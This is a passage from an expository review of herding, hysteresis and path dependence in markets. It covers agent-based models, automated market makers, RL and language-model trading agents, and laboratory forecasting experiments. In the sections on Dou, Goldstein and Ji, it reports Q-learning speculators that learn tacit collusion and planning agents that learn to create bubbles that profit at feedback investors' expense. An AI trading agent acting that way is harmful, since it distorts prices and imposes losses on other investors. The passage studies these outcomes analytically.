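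With a C of 5, a threshold would take more than six years to cover the same 15%. Even this slow push can have an effect, because investors who face no pressure keep their positions for about two years on average.

The estimate for real markets comes from a guess about fund managers, not from trading data, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess. If outnumbered investors held out for two years instead of 80 days, C would still be about 16, above both limits.

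The model's omissions are a more serious problem. Investors know the exact split between owners and non-owners and react to it directly. In the 2010 version, the split became uneven even when the slow investors' trades had no price impact. No trader knows the correct price, so nobody trades to correct a mispricing. Lamba accepts that traders who did this could counteract herding, but argues that they often have short horizons and cannot be sure what the asset is worth. The simulations do not test how many of these traders it would take to restore stability.

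Increasing the noise in the thresholds made a negligible difference in the 2010 simulations but weakened the effect of herding in the later ones. Even with more noise, nearly all the investors in the later simulations could still end up on one side when C was 100.

Competition may not remove herding either. In an earlier study that Lamba cites, investors with different tendencies to herd earned similar returns before trading costs. After costs, those who herded most did significantly worse, so competition would select against them only because of trading costs.

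### How a one-sided market reverses

The majority builds up slowly over months or years but can reverse very quickly. Each switch moves the price by about 0.0004%, so a 1% fall causes another 1% fall (a feedback gain of 1) if it produces 2,500 more sellers than buyers. This rarely happens in an evenly split market, because a fall makes some investors sell and others buy.

In a one-sided market, few buyers are left to offset the sellers. Suppose all 100,000 investors own the asset, and the lower thresholds at which they sell are spread evenly between 5% and 25% below the current price. Within that range, each one-point fall triggers about 5,000 sales, which push the price down about two more points (a gain of about 2). Once bad news pushes the price into the range, it keeps falling without further news until most investors have sold.

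Many cascades in the simulation were small, and several could fail to correct a mispricing before a large one did. Some large cascades overshot and left the asset mispriced in the other direction. When the split briefly became even, the thresholds of owners and non-owners were still distributed differently, so the market soon became one-sided again.

These simulations show that the market's memory lasts for years, but they do not show whether it is permanent. Lamba did not compare a disturbed market with an undisturbed copy that received the same news. Large cascades can carry the market from one extreme to the other, so its long-run averages may not depend on where it started.

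### When riding a herd makes riding pay

Lamba's investors join the majority because the model puts them under pressure to do so. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows how traders who care only about profit can end up doing the same. Aldridge's market is a constant-product pool in which a herd buys after every price rise and sells after every fall, whether or not this is profitable. Other traders can ride the herd by taking a position in the direction of the last price move, lean against it by taking the opposite position, or stay out. They close each position one round later and pay a fee for the round trip.

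If the price keeps moving in the same direction, the herd's next orders push it further and a rider gains the full size of one such push. If the price turns, the herd's two pushes cancel and the rider gains nothing from them. The average profit from riding is therefore

λ·h·q − f

where λ is the price impact of a unit order, h is the size of the herd, q is the probability that the next price move has the same direction as the last, and f is the fee. News affects individual trades but averages out, as does the riders' own price impact, because they push the price one way when they open positions and the other way when they close them.

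Riders still affect their own profit by changing q. While a trend continues, the orders of riders closing positions cancel those of riders opening them. Just after the price turns upwards, however, riders who had sold buy back, and new riders also buy. Riders therefore help a new trend survive its first round, and the trend is more likely to continue when there are more of them.

In Aldridge's example, λ is 1 and h is 0.3. So if a typical piece of news moves the price by 1%, the herd moves it by 0.3%, and the other traders would move it by 1% if they all opened positions in the same direction. The fee is 0.2%. The payoff formula gives the following results when nobody leans.

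| Share of traders riding | Chance that the price keeps its direction | Profit before fee | Profit after fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.8% | 0.185% | −0.015% |
| 21% | 66.7% | 0.200% | 0 |
| 50% | 70.3% | 0.211% | +0.011% |
| 100% | 72.1% | 0.216% | +0.016% |

Riding loses money when riders make up less than about 21% of traders, so riders leave, which increases the losses of those who remain. Above that share, riding makes money and attracts more riders. Aldridge tested this with simulated learners who gradually favoured whichever choice had paid better. The share of riders among them fell to 0.9% when it started at 15%, and rose to 98% when it started at 40%.

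Both runs also began with 15% of traders leaning against the herd. These traders partly offset the riders, so the second run started with a net 25% riding, still above the boundary. Almost all the leaners soon gave up in both runs, because a leaner loses whatever a rider gains before the fee and also pays the fee.

A temporary change in the fee can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose nobody is riding and the exchange cuts the fee to 0.15%. Riding is then profitable even for the first trader to try it, so eventually everyone rides. When the exchange restores the fee to 0.2%, riding remains profitable because everyone is doing it. To stop the riding, the exchange would have to raise the fee above 0.216%. With everyone riding, a run of falling prices lasts 3.59 rounds on average, compared with 2.62 with the herd alone.

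This is hysteresis in a market with three equilibria. Two are stable, one where nobody rides and one where everyone does, and the third, at 21%, is unstable. The mechanism therefore differs from that of the Brock–Hommes model, in which contrarians overshoot a single equilibrium. It also operates only in a narrow range of fees, from 0.185% to 0.216%. Below that range, everyone eventually rides from any starting point, and above it nobody does.

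### Market makers who leave together

Aldridge then adds market makers, who earn a spread for taking the other side of the herd's orders and close their positions one round later. Like leaners, they lose λ·h·q on the position, but the spread can cover the loss. In the example, the spread is 0.2%, and together the market makers can absorb all of the herd's orders, which total 0.3 units a round. The riders' fee is now 0.12%, so riding is profitable with or without the market makers.

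Each unit of orders that market makers absorb cancels the effect of one unit of riders' orders on price trends. If riders' combined orders (their "capital") are 0.5 units and market makers absorb 0.3, trends are as persistent as they would be with 0.2 units of rider capital and no market makers. Market makers break even when the difference is 0.21, because q is then two thirds and their losses equal the 0.2% they earn.

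While market makers are active, rider capital therefore has to reach 0.51 before they start losing money. They then all leave, and the average run of falling prices rises from 3.00 to 3.37 rounds. If rider capital falls back to 0.4, they do not return. Nobody is absorbing orders, so the net figure is also 0.4, and a market maker who came back alone would lose money. They return only when rider capital drops below 0.21. The 0.3 gap between the two thresholds equals the flow they absorbed before they left.

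The gap exists because each market maker is too small to affect the trend. A single firm able to absorb all 0.3 units could return when rider capital was 0.4, because its return would reduce the net figure to 0.1. By Aldridge's formula, its loss per unit would then be about 0.193%, less than the 0.2% spread. Small firms could do the same by agreeing to return together. The hysteresis therefore comes from a failure to coordinate, and a market with one dominant market maker might not have it.

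Aldridge simulated learning market makers while slowly raising and then lowering rider capital. The market makers left when rider capital reached about 0.6 and returned only when it had fallen to about 0.1. They switched late in both directions because learning slows when gains and losses are small. An observer who used this gap of about 0.5 to measure the hysteresis in the payoffs would therefore have overestimated it.

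A market maker can also return late for reasons unrelated to other firms. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) analyses a single firm that pays one fixed cost to start quoting prices and another to stop. Because of these costs, the firm needs better conditions to start quoting than to continue, as with Lamba's factory. This gap exists whenever either cost is above zero.

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 may be a real example of late return. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) reports that market makers stepped back as forced liquidations surged. According to CfC St. Moritz's *Did the October 10 Crash Permanently Reshape Crypto Liquidity?*, the value of orders within 1% of Bitcoin's price fell from about $8 million to $3 million, then stabilized at about $6 million. Amberdata's *The Liquidity That Vanished* reports that orders within 0.1% of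 the price fell from $48 million to $26 million and had recovered only to $29 million three months later.

These figures are consistent with hysteresis, but they don't establish it. Market makers may have lost capital in the crash or faced more volatile prices afterwards, and in either case the conditions that supported the earlier liquidity had not returned. A test would need to measure trend-chasing capital and show that it had fallen back to its earlier level while liquidity had not recovered.

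### Why a rebate can do more than a fee

A high enough uniform fee on all trades can drive out traders who ride the herd. But it won't get anyone to trade against the herd, because doing so loses money even without a fee. If market makers also had to pay the fee, they would earn less and could withdraw, which is what the exchange wanted to prevent.

A rebate to market makers works because it rewards only those who take the other side. In the example, raising their income from 0.20% to 0.21% moves the point at which they leave from 0.51 to 0.77 and the point at which they return from 0.21 to 0.47. The gap is still 0.3, so hysteresis remains possible, but market makers can survive more trend chasing and return sooner after a collapse. If their income is above about 0.217%, they never leave, because even unlimited rider capital cannot make trends persistent enough for their losses to exceed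 their income.

A small cut in income can do just as much damage. With income at 0.18%, market makers leave when rider capital reaches 0.24. They do not return even if every rider leaves, because the herd alone makes trends too persistent for one small market maker to profit.

Aldridge recommends combining the rebate with a separate fee on traders who take liquidity, which is called maker–taker pricing. A fee larger than the riders' profit would drive them out, while the rebate would keep the market makers in place. The model is a useful argument for treating the two groups differently, but its numbers are too sensitive to small changes to be used to set a real rebate.

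### What the result assumes

Aldridge's conclusion that leaning never pays holds only if no outside price corrects the pool's price. Many pools trade assets that are also available elsewhere. If a herd pushes the pool's price above the price on another exchange, an arbitrageur can profit by selling in the pool and buying on the exchange. Aldridge names this negative feedback and market makers as the two possible sources of stability. If arbitrageurs act quickly enough, they reverse the herd's push before riders can profit from it.

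But an outside price does not guarantee that liquidity stays. *Optimal Exit Time for Liquidity Providers in Automated Market Makers* (2025) studies people who supply the reserves of such pools. When the pool's price strays too far from the outside price, they do best to leave before arbitrageurs close the gap at their expense. Herding may also affect the outside price itself, in the market where that price is set.

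Assuming linear impact is fairly safe for the pool when orders move the price by only about 1%, but less so for a stock exchange. Under square-root impact, a round trip can leave the price changed, so riders' own price impact need not average out and the payoff formula may not hold.

The model also keeps λ the same after market makers leave. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) approximates the cost of executing an order as inversely proportional to the liquidity available, so losing 40% of liquidity raises that cost by two thirds. In Aldridge's example, if the departure of market makers raised λ by even 5%, they would not return until rider capital fell below about 0.04.

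The least realistic assumption may be that the herd never learns or runs out of money. If the herd shrank by 10% with the fee at 0.2%, riding would lose money even if everyone did it. All the riders would leave and would not come back when the herd recovered. The outcome in which everyone rides might therefore not last in a market where herd-followers lost wealth or changed their behaviour.

Real prices also show much less herding than the example does. Aldridge measured the variance ratio for hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. This ratio is the variance of two-hour returns divided by twice the variance of one-hour returns, and it exceeds 1 when price moves tend to continue. The ratios were between 1.010 and 1.017, statistically indistinguishable from 1, whereas the example's herd would produce a ratio of about 1.23 if it traded without riders or market makers. Stronger feedback could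 still exist over shorter periods or in particular episodes.

### Two outcomes from the same starting point

Lasting differences between markets can arise even if traders neither herd nor learn. Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher (2025), in *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange*, simulated 10,000 traders who each began with 174.4 units of money and 20 shares, initially priced at 10. In every period, each trader drew a random forecast of the price change, between −15% and +15%, then offered to buy one share if the forecast was positive or sell one if it was negative. Traders could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own.

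In this model, an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each period's forecasts were percentage changes from the price of the last trade, so the price could not recover once it reached zero. In 50 runs of 5,000 periods each, the price fell to zero 28 times and settled at around 6 the other 22 times.

Chance determined which of the two outcomes each run reached, while the trading rules and the traders' limited money and shares made both outcomes possible. The runs started from identical conditions, but the traders' forecasts were random and differed between runs. With the same random draws, the runs would have been identical. In their abstract, Steinbacher and colleagues stress the identical initial conditions and describe the two outcomes as "not a result of randomness", but in the body of the paper they attribute the split to small random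 variations.

The runs in which the price fell to zero began to separate clearly from those in which it stayed positive after about 650 to 700 periods. Three methods put the boundary between the two groups at a price of about 3.5 to 3.7. Either outcome is possible only within a limited range of starting money. With less money the price always falls to zero, and with more it always stays positive.

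Steinbacher and colleagues also interpret small positive Lyapunov exponents as a sign of weak chaos. But when the time delay used in the calculation increases tenfold, from 50 to 500, their estimate falls about ninefold, from about 0.00098 to 0.00011 per period. This suggests that the estimates mostly reflect the method. Random forecasts drive the model, so irregular prices are not evidence of deterministic chaos.

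The two outcomes are better evidence of lasting memory, because random events early in a run can determine whether the shares end up worthless. Comparing disturbed and undisturbed copies of each run would test this directly, but the runs would need to be longer. The last collapse came in period 4,607 of 5,000, so some of the 22 surviving markets might have failed later. However, their final prices were between 5.37 and 6.62, well above the estimated boundary.

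## What trained trading agents do in simulated markets

Most of the traders described so far follow rules that a researcher wrote. In reinforcement learning, the researcher decides only what an agent observes, what it can do and what reward it receives, and the agent finds a strategy by trial and error. This strategy, called a policy, turns each observation into an action.

A market of trained trading agents can depend on the past in two ways. First, training history, including lucky and unlucky trades early on, affects which policies the agents learn. Researchers can measure this effect by training the agents many times with different starting values and random draws, then comparing the policies. Second, market history, the sequence of prices and trades after training, affects what the agents do next even when their policies are fixed. Researchers can measure this by keeping the policies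 fixed, disturbing the market briefly and checking whether it recovers.

### Agents that cannot move the price

Some experiments can't produce feedback because the agents' trades don't affect prices. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents on about two years of recorded hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, ETC and SUI. Each agent observed recent returns, volatility, the time of day and its own position. Every hour it could move half its money into or out of the currency. Its reward was its return relative to recent volatility, minus trading costs and a penalty for holding the currency during a crash.

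Aldridge and colleagues created three types of trader by changing the reward. A "rational arbitrageur" received extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading, a "manipulator" received a bonus for trading a lot, and a "herd-follower" received one for following recent price moves. Each type trained alone. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, and manipulators had the fewest but longest.

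"Stress" here means an hour in which the agent's own portfolio lost more than 2%. An agent with half its money in the currency has such an hour only if the price falls by more than about 4%, so the results depend on how much each agent held when the recorded price fell. Prices would have been the same if the "manipulator" had never traded. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that these measures describe the strategies and not the market. The experiment therefore can't show whether herd-followers cause crashes.

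Training still affected what the agents did. The arbitrageur for AAVE ended up never holding the currency with one training method, but traded actively on the same prices with another. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to chance, because the paper describes its results as averages over five random seeds in one place and as single training runs in another.

### Two speculators who could gain by trading less

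Trades move the price in the experiments in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). In each round, two speculators trade a new asset whose value they know, and noise traders add random orders. Other investors sell when the price is above its usual level and buy when it is below, without trying to estimate the value of that round's asset. A market maker sets the price from the total order flow, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

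In the main setting, the uninformed investors sell 500 more units for every $1 that the price rises, so buying 500 units raises the price by about $1. Suppose the asset is worth $1.20 more than usual and there is no noise. Each speculator's profit then depends on both speculators' orders.

| Orders | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each buy 150 | $0.60 | $90 | $90 |
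| A buys 200, B buys 150 | $0.70 | $100 | $75 |
| A and B each buy 200 | $0.80 | $80 | $80 |

Two self-interested speculators who met only once would each buy 200. In a perfect cartel, each would buy 150 and earn more, but the price would be 60 cents below the asset's value instead of 40.

The speculators in the experiment were algorithms that did not know these rules, or even that they had a rival. Each used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. A situation consisted of the last round's price and asset value and the current asset value. With 15 possible order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each round, the algorithm updated the entry for the order it had just placed:

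new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

Here 0.01 is the learning rate and 0.95 is the weight on future profit. The algorithm chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 training sessions for each setting. A session ended only when neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million rounds. With little noise, the speculators on average achieved about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

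### Restraint that depends on the last price

When there was little noise, the speculators learned to place small orders after moderate price moves and large orders after strong ones. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A speculator who buys too much gains for one round, but the larger price move then leads both speculators to trade aggressively, which lowers their profits.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to markets where training had finished. An order equal to about 0.25% of a speculator's typical trade produced no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made both speculators trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts. The response was much weaker a round later. When Dou and colleagues trained speculators that could not see the last price, the gain from collusion disappeared.

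Training can produce this strategy even though the algorithms don't reason about punishment. In the $1.20 example, a rival that is still choosing at random buys about 175 on average. If we count only immediate profits, buying 200 then earns about $90 and buying 150 earns about $82.50, so both algorithms start to favour 200. But once both buy 200, each earns only $80, and each algorithm's profit estimate for buying 200 gradually falls below its estimate for buying 150.

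If both then switch to 150 after moderate price moves, they earn $90 each. The price moves moderately again, which returns them to the same situation and further raises their estimate of the small order's value. After strong price moves, large orders remain the better choice. The algorithms have learned when to hold back just by updating the entries in their tables.

Market history has little lasting effect here, since the speculators' response to a disturbance mostly fades within about two rounds. They also carry no holdings forward, because each round has a new asset.

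### Restraint that comes from bad luck

When noise traders place large orders, speculators can tell little from the last price about what their rival did, so price-trigger strategies fail. The speculators still earned more than the competitive profit because they had learned to undervalue large orders.

Suppose a large order is really worth $80 and a small one $75. If bad luck lowers the algorithm's estimate for the large order to $70, it switches to the small one and may never try the large one again. If good luck raises the estimate to $90, the algorithm keeps placing large orders, and further results bring the estimate back down. The algorithm therefore corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. Large orders are affected most because noise changes their profits more. Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning, because the algorithm discards good strategies too early.

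The learning rate affects how easily this happens. In the high-noise setting, noise typically moves the price by 20 cents, which changes the profit on an order of 200 by $40. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate reflects roughly the last few hundred results for that entry, so noise trading alone leaves it with a typical error of about $2.80, more than half of the large order's $5 advantage over the small one in this example. In the low-noise setting, noise typically changes the profit on the same order by only 4 cents.

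When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator in the high-noise market to trade more, it earned more that round and its rival earned less. The rival did not react, and the first speculator then went back to its smaller orders. Changing the weight that the algorithms gave to future profit made little difference in this market, whereas in the low-noise market a higher weight strengthened collusion. This fits the explanation that the threat of punishment sustains collusion only in the low-noise market, because such a threat deters an algorithm only if it gives weight to future profit.

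In theory, price-trigger strategies should also fail when uninformed investors are scarce, however little noise there is. The market maker then sets prices mainly by estimating the asset's value from the order flow, and speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. The simulations do not test this well. In the setting meant to represent scarcity, uninformed investors sell 5 units for each $1 rise in price, instead of 500. Under the paper's pricing formula, the market maker's estimate of the asset's value still has a weight of only 0.1/(5² + 0.1), or about 0.4%, in the price. The main change is that the speculators' orders become about 100 times smaller, so the same amount of noise is much larger relative to them.

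### What training leaves to chance

Dou and colleagues report that different starting estimates had little effect on the results. Random events during training mattered more at intermediate noise levels. Almost all sessions ended in price-trigger strategies when noise was low and in over-pruning when it was high, but at intermediate levels some sessions ended in each. Two markets with identical rules could therefore end up with speculators that respond differently to a disturbance.

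Over-pruning could also cause hysteresis in the policies. If noise trading became much lighter after training, the algorithms would be unlikely to try large orders again, because their small orders would earn about as much on average as before. They could therefore keep placing small orders long after the heavy noise that led them to do so had ended. The experiments with brief shocks do not test this, because a fair test would have to change the noise level for a long time and let learning continue.

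Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during US trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues point out that firms can train their algorithms in simulated markets instead. But rival firms would normally train separately, and algorithms that learned to trade less aggressively against one opponent might not do so against one they hadn't trained with.

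It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other learning methods. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes that most work on reinforcement learning in economics and finance uses Q-learning with tables. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, which might correct some underestimates or spread them to more situations. Dou and colleagues argue that over-pruning is a general feature of reinforcement learning, because any agent that favours seemingly good actions collects less evidence about seemingly bad ones.

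Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour, requiring that profits exceed the competitive level and that each speculator could gain briefly by trading more at the others' expense. Brown's objection is strongest for over-pruning, where no threat deters speculators from trading more. It does not affect the finding that prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid, with or without such a threat.

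### Speculators that plan a bubble

Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* summarizes other work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on speculators that plan over several rounds. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train speculators with explicit planning modules in a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When this feedback was strong, the speculators learned to create bubbles and profit from them. They also learned to create negative bubbles, in which the price falls too far.

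A simple example shows why feedback makes this profitable. Suppose each share bought raises the price by $1 and each share sold lowers it by $1. Two speculators buy five shares each, raising the price from $100 to $110 at an average cost of $105 a share. Feedback investors respond by buying five shares, which raises the price to $115. The speculators then sell all ten shares at an average of $110 and together make $50. The feedback investors sell last, which returns the price to $100 and leaves them with a $50 loss. Without them, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price and made nothing.

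Each speculator also has a reason to stop cooperating and sell first. If one sells all five shares before the other, it gets an average of $112.50 a share and the other gets $107.50. According to Luohan Academy, the algorithms coordinated without communicating, through price-trigger rules that extended over time. Such rules are hard to enforce when no large bubble forms, because there is little way to punish a speculator that breaks them.

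Goldstein (2026) reports that speculators using "coupled Q-learning" bought aggressively together, then sold together and caused a crash-like reversal. Goldstein concludes that such algorithms can make prices more volatile, more fragile and less informative.

This is stronger evidence of instability than the earlier experiments, in which speculators mostly kept prices from moving far enough. It is not necessarily evidence of lasting memory, because in the simple example the price returns to $100, although the feedback investors are poorer and might trade less next time. The speculators' strategy works only while these investors keep trading at a loss.

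### When everyone who trades owns the asset

Learning agents can also push prices up without exploiting anyone. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models the two sides of a whole market as one market maker and one market taker. The maker chooses how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and the taker chooses how much to trade. Price impact grows with the square root of the order's size. Both agents hold cash and shares, and neither can borrow, or sell shares it does not own. Each tries to increase the market value of its portfolio.

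The taker pays or receives the price after impact, and random news then changes that price by zero on average. Neither side therefore expects to gain from the trade itself. The only expected gain comes from a rise in the value of shares they already own:

expected gain = shares owned × expected price rise

Both own shares, so both benefit from a higher price. The maker learns to let purchases raise the price and to keep sales from lowering it. If half of the trades are purchases, and each purchase raises the price by 2% while sales leave it unchanged, then after 100 trades the price is typically about 2.7 times what it would have been if only news had moved it.

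Foscari and colleagues measured overpricing by comparing the price with a copy that moved with the same news but not with trades. In their simulations, both agents repeatedly adjusted their strategies in the direction that increased their expected gain. All the simulations, which started from a grid of strategies, moved towards persistent overpricing. Foscari and colleagues also proved that learners reach it in finite time if their updates increase overpricing enough on average. A separate analysis found that agents that maximize long-run growth in wealth have the same incentive to overprice.

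Memory here works in almost the opposite way to memory in the speculator experiments. The starting strategies did not change the direction of learning, but past trades affect the price permanently. Nothing in the model pulls the price back towards its fundamental value, so any overpricing would remain if trading stopped. This permanence comes from the pricing rule and would exist even if the agents never learned, while learning determines whether upward or downward impacts accumulate.

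Foscari and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept that leaves out opposing forces, and do not predict that real prices will rise without limit. One such force is the need for cash. The two sides' combined cash never changes, so their combined gains exist only on paper. Another force is competition within each side, since a trader who owns few shares gains little from pushing up the price for everyone else.

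They also predict that learning agents will not cause mispricing in markets where the total supply of the asset is zero, such as prediction markets, where every bet has someone on the other side. They support this with a proof that having no price impact is an equilibrium of the competitive part of the game, but the proof does not show that learners reach that equilibrium. The model also forbids negative holdings, so if total supply were zero, neither agent could own or sell anything. Testing the prediction properly would require a model that lets agents take either side of a bet.

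### One policy for many kinds of trader

The population an agent trains in can change what it learns. Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, trained one neural network to control all the traders in a simulated market. The traders differed in risk aversion, patience and the quality of their information. The network's inputs were each trader's characteristics and holdings, recent returns and volatility, the volume of waiting orders, and a noisy estimate of the share's value. At each step, one randomly chosen trader placed an order, and an order book matched buyers with sellers, so trades could move the price.

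Patient traders learned to offer prices that were good for them and wait, while impatient ones accepted worse prices to trade quickly. The traders' rewards reflected their patience, but nobody had programmed these roles. Half of all orders were matched within 13 steps, and about 2% expired unmatched after 200 steps.

Hashimoto and colleagues then made extreme attitudes to risk more common while keeping the range of risk aversion the same. In the original population, the amount that traders bought or sold changed gradually with their risk aversion. In the new one, traders switched sharply from buying to selling at a particular level of risk aversion. Traders with the same preferences could therefore learn to behave differently depending on the other traders in the population. This is dependence on training history, though the comparison appears to use only one trained network for each population,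 so chance during training could explain some of the difference.

Traders also seemed to do better when their patience varied. Over five simulations, their combined score averaged 1,017, compared with 862 when all had the same patience. But part of that gap may come from how the score discounts later rewards. A reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total if each later reward is multiplied by a further 0.90, and 50 if the factor is 0.98, so one trader of each kind would average 30. Two traders with the midpoint factor, 0.94, would average about 17 from the same rewards. A fairer comparison kept the differences in patience but hid them from the network. The score then fell to 607, which suggests that the network used those differences.

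The simulated returns matched real ones on several measures, including how often extreme moves occurred and how long volatile periods lasted. This match is weak evidence that the traders learned as real investors do. Hashimoto and colleagues had adjusted the mix of traders to fit real data, and a simpler model in which traders switch between preset forecasting rules also passed all four of their qualitative tests.

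The experiment also does not show that learning keeps prices close to fundamental value. The rewards included a penalty when the price stayed too far above or below that value, and another when there were too few waiting orders. Real traders do not automatically face either penalty. Testing whether learning stabilizes the market would require retraining the network without these penalties.

### When learning continues during trading

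Training history and market history are no longer separate if agents keep learning while they trade. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) analyse a market with rational investors and one Q-learning trader. The trader buys more when it estimates that trading is worthwhile, its purchases affect returns, and those returns change its estimates. The market state therefore includes the trader's estimates as well as the price.

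This loop makes returns partly predictable and makes volatility vary with the state of the market. The effects depend on the trader's size and learning rate. Greater volatility does not necessarily leave investors worse off. When rational investors have strong reasons to share risk, the Q-learner can profit and still raise their average welfare by taking on some of the risk they want to sell.

### Language models as traders

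A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it trades, so the experiment does not add to its training. Market history reaches the model through its prompt, which may include past prices, its own trades and instructions about its goals. Changing those instructions can change its policy without retraining, so two experiments that use the same model with different prompts may be testing different traders.

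In *Machine Spirits*, only some mixtures of language-model traders produced a bubble in every run. If the models' weights and instructions stayed the same between runs, training history cannot explain why the other mixtures' results varied. The variation would have to come from randomness in the models' answers or in the market, which trading then amplified. Differences between mixtures, however, can reflect what the models learned before they entered the market, so one mixture's results may be of little use in predicting another's.

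Copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge an asset's value by about $1. If their errors are independent, the error in their average estimate is typically 10 cents. If half the variance of each error is common to all of them, the error is about 71 cents, and adding thousands more copies barely reduces it. Shared errors are one way the agents that worry the Bank of England could react in unison without communicating. Giving the copies different instructions would help only if it made their errors less alike.

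## Evidence from laboratory and real markets

People can make the same errors, just as copies of a language model do, even when they never see one another's forecasts. In *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) paid 78 people to predict prices over 50 rounds in 13 artificial markets of six people each. In this type of study, called a learning-to-forecast experiment, people only make forecasts, and a computer turns them into trades and a price. The researchers therefore know the market's equilibrium exactly, which nobody does for a real stock.

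### Two markets with the same equilibrium

Six of the markets worked like a market for a crop. Producers who expect a high price grow more, which lowers the price, so

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

The other seven worked like an asset market, where a high forecast raises demand:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

The crop market and the asset market both have a single equilibrium price of 60, and noise typically moves the price by only 0.5. If the average forecast rises by 1, the price falls by 0.95 in the crop market and rises by 0.95 in the asset market. Participants received a general description of their market but not the price formula.

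If everyone forecast the last price, any deviation would halve in about 14 rounds in both kinds of market. In the crop markets, the price converged much faster, usually settling near 60 well before the tenth round. In the asset markets, the price drifted slowly around 60, and in some it was still unclear after 50 rounds whether it would ever settle.

The difference arises because people who share a mistaken forecast are far from the resulting price in the crop market but close to it in the asset market. If everyone forecasts 70, the crop price is 50.5, so everyone is wrong by 19.5 and has good reason to change. The asset price is 69.5, so everyone is almost right and earns close to the maximum, even though the price is far from equilibrium. Forecasters in the asset markets also agreed sooner. Most people in every asset market were within 5% of the price by round 4, compared with round 8 in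 the crop markets. After Heemeijer and colleagues excluded rounds with obvious slips, more than 60% of the squared forecasting error was, on average, common to the group in both kinds of market.

### The rules people learn

In a later version of the experiment, the equilibrium changed without warning from 56 to 41 and then to 62. Hommes (2025) reports in *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics* that the price in the eight crop markets moved quickly to each new level. In the eight asset markets, it moved slowly towards the new level and then overshot it by a wide margin.

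Simulated learners that reproduced these results ended up with a different forecasting rule in each market. In the crop market, they forecast the average of the last price and their own last forecast. In the asset market, they forecast roughly the last price plus 0.9 times its last change.

The first rule corrects a shared mistake almost at once. If everyone forecasts 70 and the crop price comes out at 50.5, the next forecast is the average of the two, 60.2, and the next price is 59.8. Under the second rule, prices correct slowly and overshoot. An asset price that starts 10 above equilibrium takes nine rounds to reach it, then falls about 3 below before turning. The swings would grow if people extrapolated more than about 1.05 times the last change.

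Each rule forecasts well in the market where people learned it, and following the trend works in the asset market partly because others do the same. A version of the Brock–Hommes model, in which people switch between four such rules according to recent accuracy, fits the asset markets closely from one round to the next. This fit is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be, because the researchers chose the four rules to match behaviour already seen in the laboratory.

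### How large bubbles become

Asset markets become much less stable when people have to forecast two rounds ahead and may forecast any price up to 1,000. *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment of this kind with six people per market. Five of the six markets had large bubbles, with prices up to 15 times the fundamental value of 60. Prices crashed only after forecasts hit the limit.

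One erratic forecaster might cause a bubble in a market of six people, so Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 to 32 people per market. Large bubbles appeared in six of the seven markets, and sooner than in the small groups. A later experiment linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to create six markets of 92 to 104 people. Two had bubbles of more than ten times fundamental value, one had a moderate bubble and three were fairly stable. So larger groups don't prevent bubbles, and markets with identical rules can have very different histories.

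Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, found that bubbles in these markets tended to grow faster than exponentially, because participants kept raising the returns they expected. Correct foresight cannot explain that pattern. Accurate forecasters could in theory sustain a bubble, but the gap between price and fundamental value would have to grow by exactly the interest rate, 5% a round, for each price to be justified by the next one.

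The strength of the feedback matters as well as its direction. In *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025) had groups of six forecast two related prices, and varied how much of a shared forecasting error carried over into those prices. From round 11 onwards, prices were on average 5% away from equilibrium when 70% of the error carried over, and 219% away when 95% did. Most theories of learning predict that prices converge in both cases, because less than the whole error carries over. In simulations fitted to the experiment, the boundary between convergence and non-convergence was roughly 85%.

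In the standard asset market, the fraction that carries over is 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate per round, so a 5% rate gives about 95%. At a realistic daily rate, the fraction would be almost 100%, so a real market would depend heavily on factors the experiments mostly leave out, such as investors who trade on their own estimates of value.

Hennequin and colleagues also tested a market where 110% carried over. Prices in some groups ended at the upper limit of 100, some ended at zero, and some kept oscillating. The researchers' limits on the price created the two extreme outcomes, although the result looks like a market with several lasting outcomes. A single participant's odd forecasts often decided where a group's price went.

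### People in a chaotic economy

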